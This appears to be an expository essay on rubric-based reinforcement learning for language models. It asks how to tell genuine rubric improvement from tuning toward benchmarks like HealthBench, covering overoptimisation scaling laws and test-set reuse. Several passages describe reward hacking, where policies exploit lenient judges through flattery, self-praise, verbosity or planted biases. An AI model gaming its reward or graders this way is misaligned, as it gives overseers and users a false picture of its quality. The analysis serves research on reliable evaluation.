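# Can Better Training Rubrics Be Told Apart from Tuning Toward Benchmarks?

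## How rubrics are used in training and where benchmarks come in

In the training of large language models, a rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a response to a prompt. The word comes from education, where teachers mark essays against such lists. Developers first used rubrics to grade responses and later to train models, a change that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*.

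Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it produce answers and rewarding the better ones. In mathematics and programming, a short program can check the answer. Nobody can write such a program for a question about a worrying symptom, where a good reply has to be correct, complete, safe and clear. A rubric breaks the question of whether a reply is good into perhaps ten smaller yes-or-no questions, which another language model can answer.

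Designers often defend a revised rubric by training a model with it and showing that the model scores higher on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method. The higher score may mean that the new rubric identifies good replies better. It may also mean that the rubric fits that one benchmark more closely, whether or not anyone intended it to. Telling these explanations apart depends a good deal on how the rubric produces a reward and at which points the benchmark influenced the rubric.

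### From written criteria to a reward

Training starts from a prompt and a rubric for that prompt. The model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes a response. A second language model, the judge, checks the response against each criterion and returns a yes or a no. The reward is the weighted share of the available points that the response has earned. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

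$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A criterion with a positive weight describes something the response should do. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and the response earns those points by avoiding the fault. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whatever the length of the rubric.

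Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give a rubric short enough to work through by hand. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed and blood pressure that keeps dropping despite treatment with clotting factor. Response A below came from the researchers' own commercial assistant, and Response B is hypothetical.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
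|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | no | yes |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | yes | no |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | yes | yes |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | no | no |

Ignoring the minus sign, the weights add up to 35. Response A earns 7 points, for a reward of 0.20. Response B earns 10 and 7 points for meeting two criteria and another 10 for avoiding the fault, for a reward of 27/35, or 0.77. Calling for help accounts for 20 of the 35 points because the rubric rewards it in one line and penalizes its absence in another. Rewording or reweighting those two lines would change what training reinforces most.

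The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then updates the policy to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

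The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the comparison within the group matters. A criterion that every response in the group satisfies, or that every response fails (the clotting-factor dose, in the example), does not affect which responses the policy learns to imitate.

### Rubrics and reward models

A reward model does the same job, but it is itself a trained model. It gives a response a score or picks the better of two, and it typically learns from many pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. Its standards are encoded in its parameters, so nobody can read them. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) give this opacity as a main reason for the turn to rubrics, since a single score leaves it unclear why one response did well and another badly.

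Some reward models also generate rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (2025) presents Rubric-RM, which has two fine-tuned parts, one that writes a rubric and one that judges responses by it. Here, "artifact" means whatever designers build to supply the reward, whether a rubric, a rubric generator or a reward model.

The doubt about benchmark gains applies to all of these. Each stands in for a quality that no one can measure directly, and its designers can change it and need a number to show that the change helped. Writing out the criteria does not remove this difficulty because, as Mahmoud and colleagues stress, a rubric is still a proxy. But it does let outsiders compare a rubric with a benchmark's criteria and look for resemblances, whereas a benchmark's influence on a reward model would be in the model's training data and parameters, and finding it takes experiments.

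### Three numbers that papers report

The artifact's own test score is measured on the artifact alone, without training a policy. Researchers show it pairs of responses in which one is known to be better and count how often it picks that one. *OpenRubrics* reports a score of 68.3 for Rubric-RM as a judge on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, against 51.8 for the same base model with prompting alone.

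The training reward is the value of the formula above, averaged over the prompts. Because training optimises this average directly, an increase shows little more than that the optimisation worked.

The policy's benchmark score measures the trained model on a test with its own prompts and scoring. This is usually the number in the abstract. *OpenRubrics* also uses HealthBench to evaluate a policy trained with Rubric-RM, so "better on HealthBench" can refer to the artifact or to the policy, and readers have to check which.

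The training reward and the benchmark score can move in opposite directions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical prompts with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. The training reward rose more or less to the end of the run, but the model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge and everything else the same, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise tracks the training reward separately from the score that a stronger judge gives on other prompts. After results like these, few would accept a rising training reward as proof of a better rubric, so claims that a rubric is better rely mostly on benchmark scores.

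### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, appears throughout this literature, partly because it has the same format as a training rubric. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user's message for the model to answer. Language models generated most of the conversations, and OpenAI filtered them for quality. The 48,562 grading criteria were written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation according to the comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

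HealthBench's scoring differs slightly from the training formula. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, HealthBench subtracts the points for each fault and divides by the positive points only. Response A from the haemophilia example then gets (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12, and response B gets 17/25, or 0.68. The official score is the mean over all conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode limits each response's score to that range instead, which would raise response A's score to 0, so HealthBench scores from different papers are not always comparable.

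For any single prompt, though, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a rescaling. GRPO removes both when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. So a team that trains with HealthBench's own criteria, weights and judge is rewarding the policy with the benchmark's score on the conversations it trains on.

HealthBench is also an imperfect measure of good medical answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians and found that they split on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had just two graders. GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians falls in the same range as their agreement with one another, 55% to 75%. Some of the score a policy can gain on HealthBench therefore comes from borderline verdicts on which doctors disagree.

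### The case of *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran one of the early studies of this kind, *Rubrics as Rewards*, at the data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 responses to each prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The prompts in their main medical experiment were about 20,000 medical questions from outside HealthBench, and GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. On HealthBench, the best of the resulting policies beat a baseline by up to 31% in relative terms. The baseline's judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

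In that best version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted sum. The paper calls this implicit aggregation and reports that it was stronger overall than adding up fixed weights, which the paper describes as potentially brittle.

A second experiment tested whether the source of the rubric matters, which required prompts with human-written criteria. It held out 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and used 3,500 of the rest for training. All the rubric rows below use the single-rating method.

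| What the judge had when it gave the reward | HealthBench score on the 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Synthetic rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Neither | 23.9% |

A rubric helps a lot when the judge has no other guidance. Even one that a language model wrote unaided adds 8.1 points. A reference answer alone helps almost as much. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" the reference-answer baseline, but the margin in this table is 0.3 points, with no error range.

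The paper reports only that human-written and synthetic rubrics perform comparably, and the data support no more than that. The gap between them is 1.1 points. The synthetic rubrics score 35.9% in this comparison, but another table in the same paper gives 37.2% for what looks like the same recipe (the model o3-mini writing rubrics with reference answers, on the same 3,500 conversations). If the two are the same recipe, repeating it changed the score by 1.3 points, more than the gap between rubrics written by physicians and those written by a language model.

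The human-written rubrics resemble the benchmark as closely as any could, since their criteria come from the same pool of physicians and have the same format. If resemblance to the benchmark were all that raised the score, they should have beaten the synthetic rubrics rather than tied with them. But the synthetic rubrics may also have drawn on the benchmark. HealthBench supplies an ideal answer, vetted by clinicians, for 4,203 of its conversations, and if those served as the reference answers, the language model was working from the benchmark's material too.

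### Where a benchmark can influence a rubric

The same study shows most of the routes by which a benchmark can reach a rubric, and none of them requires bad faith.

- The benchmark's prompts can become the training prompts, or decide which ones the designers collect. In the second experiment Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench conversations. For their science experiments they copied no test questions, but they did pick about 20,000 prompts to match the subject categories of GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test on which they then reported results.
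- Its criteria can become the training criteria, or a model for them. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trains on 2,000 HealthBench conversations with the physicians' rubrics and tests on 2,500 others. Holding out conversations does not always hold out criteria, since HealthBench has 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across 3,671 of its conversations. A team can also share only part of the scoring scheme: *Health-SCORE* (2026) weights all criteria equally in training and keeps HealthBench's own weights for the evaluation.
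- Its judge can supply the reward, in which case the policy may learn that judge's particular leniencies and collect on them again at test time. GPT-4o-mini gave both the rewards and the main test scores in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and GPT-4.1 did both in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, where the stated reason was to spare the reinforcement-learning baseline a mismatch between judges.
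- Its scores can guide the designer's choice among versions. Gunjal and colleagues compared roughly a dozen kinds of rubric on the same 1,000 conversations, with and without penalties, with and without importance labels, and from six different language models. They published all the scores as a study of rubric design. A team that ran the same comparison and kept only the winner would have fitted its rubric to those 1,000 conversations without copying a word of them.

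## What counts as genuine improvement and what counts as benchmark tuning

We can't tell from any of these routes whether a rubric got better. A criterion copied from HealthBench can still be good, and a rubric written without knowledge of HealthBench can raise a policy's HealthBench score by training it to pad its answers. So it makes sense to define improvement by the rubric's effect on the trained policies, and to treat the rubric's history as evidence about that effect.

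### Two shares of one gain

Suppose a team revises its rubric, trains one policy with the old version and one with the new, and keeps everything else the same. The second policy scores higher on the reported benchmark. Let $B$ be the benchmark score, $Q$ the target quality (how good the medical advice really is, say) and $Z$ whatever else goes into the score, all on one scale. Then $B = Q + Z$, and the gain splits in the same way:

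$$\Delta B = \Delta Q + \Delta Z$$

The first term is the improvement. The second is benchmark tuning plus some luck in the training runs, and the team can average out the luck by repeating the runs.

Nobody observes $Q$ directly, so the definitions need a testable form. An artifact has improved if policies trained with it gain target quality across prompts, judges and criteria that its designers did not consult. Benchmark tuning is the part of the gain that depends on features specific to the reported benchmark, such as its questions, its judge's tendencies or the wording of its criteria. Designers who look at a benchmark's scores have consulted it, even if they never read its questions.

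Most gains will combine genuine improvement with benchmark tuning, so the question is usually how much of the gain comes from each. The two effects can also have opposite signs. An 8-point gain may consist of 6 points from better quality and 2 from tuning, or of 9 points from tuning and a 1-point loss from worse quality.

Neither definition depends on intent. Suppose two teams write the same rubric, word for word, one by copying criteria from the benchmark and the other by drawing on years of clinical practice. Both rubrics train the same policy, and patients who use it get the same advice. A definition based on intent would have to count only one of the rubrics as an improvement. Copying does affect how far the benchmark score should be trusted as evidence, because the first team could expect a high score whether or not the criteria were any good.

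This problem arose in school testing decades ago. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2001), Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton distinguished meaningful score gains from inflated ones and argued that the traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for validating a gain. Koretz explained why in an interview with Education Week (2008). A test samples a small part of a subject, much as a poll samples voters, and this does little harm until people have something to gain from a higher score and concentrate on the sampled part. One remedy is to look at a second test. A researcher at the policy institute RAND said in Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) that if scores rise sharply on the test that matters to people and stay flat on the other, "you have to worry about inflated test scores."

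### Dividing the gain into layers

A team can also replace one part of the benchmark at a time and see how much of the gain remains. The numbers below are invented. To put the tests on one scale, the team divides each gain by the standard deviation of a fixed set of other models' scores on that test, then multiplies by ten. A gain of +8 therefore means 0.8 standard deviations.

| Test | Gain of the new policy over the old | Lost at this step |
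|---|---|---|
| Reported benchmark | +8 | |
| Fresh prompts of the same kind | +7 | 1 |
| Fresh prompts, another judge | +5 | 2 |
| Fresh prompts, another judge, criteria by other authors | +2 | 3 |
| Fresh prompts, experts pick the better response without a rubric | −1 | 3 |

One point of the gain depended on the benchmark's own questions, two on its judge, three on its authors' choice of criteria, and another three on the use of a checklist for scoring. Experts who read the whole replies slightly prefer the old policy. If their preference is the best available measure of target quality, the new rubric made the model slightly worse, and tuning accounts for 9 points, one more than the total gain of 8.

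A team that stopped after the second row would have reported, correctly, that seven-eighths of its gain carries over to new questions. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on post-training, explains why such a result can mislead by separating overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at the measured task, but the measure has drifted away from what users want. Testing on new prompts detects only overfitting, because an over-optimised model improves on those prompts too.

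A point lost after replacing the judge or the criteria indicates tuning only if the replacement measures the same quality about as well as the original. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable graders, reports that on the harder half of disputed rubric items, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, where guessing would get 50%. Replacing a good judge with one near the bottom of that range would shrink even a real gain. New criteria carry a similar risk, because the people who write them may care about tone when the rubric improved accuracy.

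Mahmoud and colleagues made two of these replacements on small open models. They first regraded the same responses against the same rubrics with a panel of three stronger judges from different companies, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. They then removed the rubric, which reversed the result of their main comparison. They call the panel a stronger reference rather than ground truth, because it agrees with human graders (a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100) about as well as human graders agree with one another.

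### Why the order of replacement matters

The table assigns two points to the judge and three to the criteria because the team happened to change the judge first. Here are all four combinations on fresh prompts, again with invented numbers.

| | Benchmark's criteria | Other authors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's judge | +7 | +2 |
| Another judge | +5 | +2 |

Suppose the benchmark's criteria often require two things at once ("names the drug and explains its main risk"), and its judge gives full credit to answers that do only one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this was the most common error their training judges made, accounting for about a third of the 53,447 cases in which they wrongly gave credit. Suppose also that the other authors' criteria each require only one thing, which the same judge can check correctly. The judge's leniency then adds two points under the benchmark's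 criteria and none under the other authors' criteria.

A team that changes the judge first will attribute two points to the judge and three to the criteria, while a team that changes the criteria first will attribute all five to the criteria. Both have measured correctly. Two of the points appear only when the lenient judge is used with the double criteria, so they can't be attributed to either alone. If the effects had been additive, the top right-hand cell would have been +4 and the order would have made no difference.

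Averaging over the possible orders, a convention from game theory known as the Shapley value, gives a single answer, with one point attributed to the judge and four to the criteria. Doing this for prompts, judge and criteria together requires testing eight combinations and averaging six orders. Expert preference without a rubric cannot be included in this average because it leaves no criteria to combine with the other elements, so it has to come last. The overall drop from +8 to +2 is the same in every order, and evaluators can report it with more confidence than any claim about which element was responsible.

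### Four ways a score and its goal come apart

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. With rubrics, this can happen at two levels. Training optimises the policy against the rubric, which can lead to reward hacking, where the policy gains reward without the quality the rubric is meant to measure. Designers also optimise the rubric against the benchmark, which can lead to benchmark tuning. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, each of which can operate at either level.

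In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In rubric training, the policy writes 16 responses, and the one with the top score is partly the best and partly the one that the judge misread most generously. If the score is quality plus an independent error $Z$ with mean zero, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

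$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality. When the errors vary as much as quality does, a response that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better. The remedy is to discount the score. Expected quality still rises with the score, so errors of this well-behaved kind can shrink a gain but cannot reverse it.

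Rare, large errors are worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the score's error has a power-law tail heavier than the goal's, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A reward between 0 and 1 has no such tail, but something similar can happen. If one response in a thousand deserves full marks and ten in a thousand get them by fooling the judge, most of the perfect scores are undeserved.

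The extremal variant arises when optimisation pushes the policy to produce answers so unlike ordinary ones that the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose a designer studies ordinary answers that mention up to four side effects of a drug, notices that the better answers have longer lists, and writes a criterion for each side effect. The trained policy then lists forty, and the patient cannot find the one that matters. Studying the ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem, because none of them had such a long list.

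*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why errors at the top of the reward scale harm training most. In the standard theory, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point, and then rescales the results so they sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response with reward 1.0 gets about 148 times the boost of a response with reward 0.5. The trained policy therefore mainly produces the responses the rubric rates highest. In the paper's idealised model, a reward that correctly ranks the best tenth of responses comes close to the optimum at moderate amounts of training, even if it misgrades the rest.

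Causal failures occur when a rubric rewards something that accompanies good answers but doesn't produce them. Well-informed doctors tend to cite guidelines by name, so a rubric might reward citations. But the doctors' knowledge produced both the citation and the good answer, and a policy can learn to cite without learning any medicine. In Manheim and Garrabrant's school example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills raises scores on two tests at once, and the link between the two scores weakens. Similarly, a policy that learns to write for checklists may gain on every benchmark that uses one, so agreement between two such benchmarks is weaker evidence of genuine improvement than it seems.

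The adversarial variant involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones. A policy can do something similar without a hostile plan, because training reinforces whatever the judge rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity among the known exploits. A response might, for example, end by praising its own thoroughness. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has happened to produce it. In an experiment that *Checking the Checkers* summarises, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies learned to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 training steps.

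Designers can be the agents too. Lambert recounts how Meta launched Llama 4 with second place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between responses. Meta had earned that place with an experimental version, tuned for those voters, that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model later ranked far down the list. Designers can therefore tune toward human preference even without a rubric, so the last row of the invented example is informative only if the designers had not been tuning to please those same experts.

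### The overoptimisation experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a proxy diverges from its goal as optimisation proceeds. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy (1.2 billion parameters in most runs) against a proxy and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

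They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning the proxy's score serves as the reward. The distance travelled is $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell along these curves:

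$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in *Chasing the Tail*). The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

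Larger proxies and more training data both helped. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation and overoptimised about as much. Gao and colleagues connected the loss of slope in $\alpha$ to regressional error and attributed most of $\beta$, the term that bends the curve down, to extremal error. They considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned against extrapolating to stronger models.

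Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) followed up in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL distance or of the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter. Optimising further than the comparisons can support adds no quality and may reduce it.

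All of this assumes that the gold model is right. Gao and colleagues say that a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want, lies outside their setup. That gap is the main difficulty in comparing a rubric with a benchmark, because treating the benchmark as gold assumes that $Z$ is zero. The gold judges in later studies have the same weakness. *Rubric Dropout* says that its gold judge's score is the best available estimate of quality, but that the judge is not ground truth. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the gold judge too, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2.

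*Chasing the Tail* shows what the assumption can hide. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to choose between the trained model's answers and a rival's, so that differing preferences would not affect the results. This is a sensible way to study overoptimisation, but it leaves out two of the layers above, another judge and other authors. They also tested on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria. Their best rubrics improved both measures. In the health domain, their 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4%, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. A lighter revision, based on one pair of merely good responses, raised the win rate to 22.4% but lowered the HealthBench score to 0.291. Differences that small may be noise, but judged by GPT-4.1's preferences alone, that revision would have looked like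 a slight improvement.

### Hard cases

Suppose HealthBench shows that a policy fails to send people with emergencies to hospital, and the designer adds a criterion for it. The change may be almost pure improvement even though the idea came from the benchmark. It counts as improvement if doctors who have not seen the criterion judge that the new policy handles emergencies better in conversations from outside the benchmark. But if the designer also copied the benchmark's requirement that the advice appear in the first two sentences, and the policy now opens its reply about a bruised knee with the ambulance number, part of the gain is tuning.

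Neglect of untested material is a less visible problem. In the interview quoted above, Koretz insisted that even a test that is "right on target" produces inflated scores if people neglect important material outside it. A rubric's weights make such neglect easy. For example, without its two lines about calling for help, the haemophilia rubric has 7 points for fluids and 8 for the dose of clotting factor. Adding a 10-point criterion for emergencies cuts the dose's share of the reward from 53% to 32%. If the policy becomes careless about doses, a benchmark with few questions on dosing will not detect it. Better alignment between test and subject does not remove the problem, and in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, Koretz (2005) recommended also relying on several measures and on professional judgement.

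A benchmark can also be the goal itself. If a hospital contracts to pay a supplier for a score of 0.60 on a named test, then $Q$ and $B$ are the same thing under that contract, and tuning is impossible by definition. Reaching that score fulfills the contract but doesn't show that the model gives better medical advice, which is a claim about a different $Q$. The RAND researcher made the same distinction about schools in the 1991 Education Week interview, saying that preparing students for a good test may be worthwhile even though their scores can exaggerate what they have learned. Such contracts are probably rarer than they seem, since a buyer who names a test usually cares about next year's patients and would be disappointed by a gain confined to the test's questions.

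A rubric that raises scores mainly by making answers longer is harder to classify, because people disagree about the value of length. Lambert notes that average users on Chatbot Arena prefer longer, more complete answers, and he argues that style has value to readers. He also describes models that beat GPT-4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval but whose results did not carry over to real use, and says that the gaming got bad enough for AlpacaEval and WildBench to add corrections for length. Such a correction removes the credit for padding, but also the credit for a longer explanation that somebody wanted.

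Whether the longer answers are an improvement depends on who uses the model. Suppose quality rises by 3 points for patients who want things explained and falls by 2 for clinicians in a hurry. The average gain is 1 point if 60% of users are patients and zero if 40% are. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, so a team has to decide whom the model is for before it sees the score. Otherwise, it can pick the users who make the gain look real.

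## Choosing among rubric versions by benchmark score

A team can also write several versions of a rubric, train a policy with each, and keep the version whose policy scores highest on the benchmark. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes the equivalent in ordinary machine learning, choosing a model's settings by their test scores, as common practice. Choosing this way inflates the winning policy's score. The inflation is part of $\Delta Z$ and can appear even when $\Delta Q$ is zero.

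### Twenty equally good rubrics

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, each scored from 0 to 1, and a policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts. The average score has a standard error of $0.30/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.95 points on a 100-point scale. Using a different 1,000 prompts from the same source would typically change the average by about that much.

Now suppose the team has written 20 equally good rubrics, so their scores differ only by chance. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring rubric will therefore look about 1.8 points better than it is, and that advantage will disappear on fresh prompts.

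This calculation treats the 20 errors as independent, which they rarely are. All the versions face the same 1,000 prompts, and an unusually hard set lowers every score together. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, only the unshared part can separate one version from another, and the expected bias is

$$\text{bias} = m_k \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation per prompt, $n$ the number of prompts and $m_k$ the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

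| Versions tried | Bias in points, independent errors | Bias in points, errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of versions, so a rough count is enough to correct for it. Readers can't make the correction if the team publishes only the winning version without saying how many it tried.

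Choosing by score still helps when the versions differ in quality. If their quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors in their scores are independent, the winner will score about 2.6 points above the average version. About 1.4 of those points reflect better quality, and the other 1.2 are luck. The team was right to pick that version, but reporting a 2.6-point gain would overstate the improvement.

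Training adds a second source of luck, because two runs with the same rubric but different random seeds produce different policies. The seed determines things like the order of the data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* cites a sweep of up to 10,000 seeds on two image benchmarks. Accuracy varied little on average, but it was easy to find seeds that did significantly better or worse than the rest.

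Suppose, for illustration, that training noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. With prompt errors correlated at 0.8, the winner's expected bias then rises from 0.8 points to 2.0, of which 1.7 come from training luck. Fresh prompts will not remove the 1.7 points, because the winning policy really does score higher than the others on prompts of this kind, even though its rubric is no better. A company that wants to ship the policy can keep the gain from this luck, but a team that wants to recommend the rubric has to train again with new seeds. It can retrain several times each with the winning rubric and the old one, rather than repeat all 20 versions, and leave the original winning run out of the average.

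### Writing each version after seeing the last score

In the example so far, the team wrote all 20 rubrics before testing any of them. More often, a team writes version 2 because version 1 scored badly. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a test set, and it can make benchmark scores much less reliable.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) explains that when $k$ rubric versions are fixed in advance and scored on $n$ test items, the largest error among the scores is of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. When the choice of each version depends on earlier scores, the largest error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 10 versions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.7 and the second by 10.

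Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove the faster growth with a simple attack on a test that has $n$ hidden yes-or-no answers:

1. Fill in $k$ answer sheets by tossing coins, submit them all, and note their scores.
2. Discard every sheet that scored below one half.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave.

With 4,000 questions, the remaining sheets are right about 50.6% of the time, because the attacker kept them for being slightly lucky. The vote combines these small advantages, so if the attacker starts with 400 sheets, it gets about 57% of the answers right, while the best single sheet gets about 52%. On any other questions, the vote is right half the time. With $k$ sheets and $n$ questions, each sheet's advantage is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The combined advantage grows in proportion to $k$, but the noise grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, so the vote's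 score exceeds 50% by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Even an honest analyst can get an inflated score by using held-out data to make choices. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst looking for attributes that predict a label. The analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes that were all unrelated to the label. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%.

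A rubric author does something similar by testing criteria one at a time and merging those that raise the benchmark score. Suppose each of 20 candidate criteria shifts the policy's scores on individual prompts up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but doesn't change the policy's true average. On 1,000 prompts, about ten criteria will appear to help, by 0.13 points each. If the shifts add up, the merged rubric will look 1.3 points better. Keeping only the best criterion would make it look 0.3 points better.

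### Limiting what the test set gives away

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the hidden data. In rubric development, the team would have a set of development prompts that it can inspect freely and a holdout that only the algorithm can read. For each new policy, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It computes the policy's average score on both sets.
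2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the development average. The team could have computed that number without help.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The team therefore learns very little about the hidden prompts until its development score becomes misleading. The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, the mathematical study of how to publish statistics without exposing any one person's data.

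The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer lies within $\tau$ of the true average for as long as the budget $B$ lasts. For $m$ policies, this needs a holdout whose size is of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

The required number of holdout prompts depends on the number of policies only through logarithms, so the team can test an enormous number of policies if few use up the budget. But the constants are large. For 20 policies, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the proof requires about 4.5 million holdout prompts, while HealthBench has 5,000 conversations. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and in their simulation a looser version with a threshold of 0.04 prevented the overfitting. But answers from that version can be off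 by up to 4 points, which is more than many differences between rubrics.

Blum and Hardt ask for less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, has to know only how good the best submission so far is:

1. It stores the best published score.
2. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step, and stores it.
3. Otherwise it publishes the old score again, and the team learns only that the new version was not clearly better.

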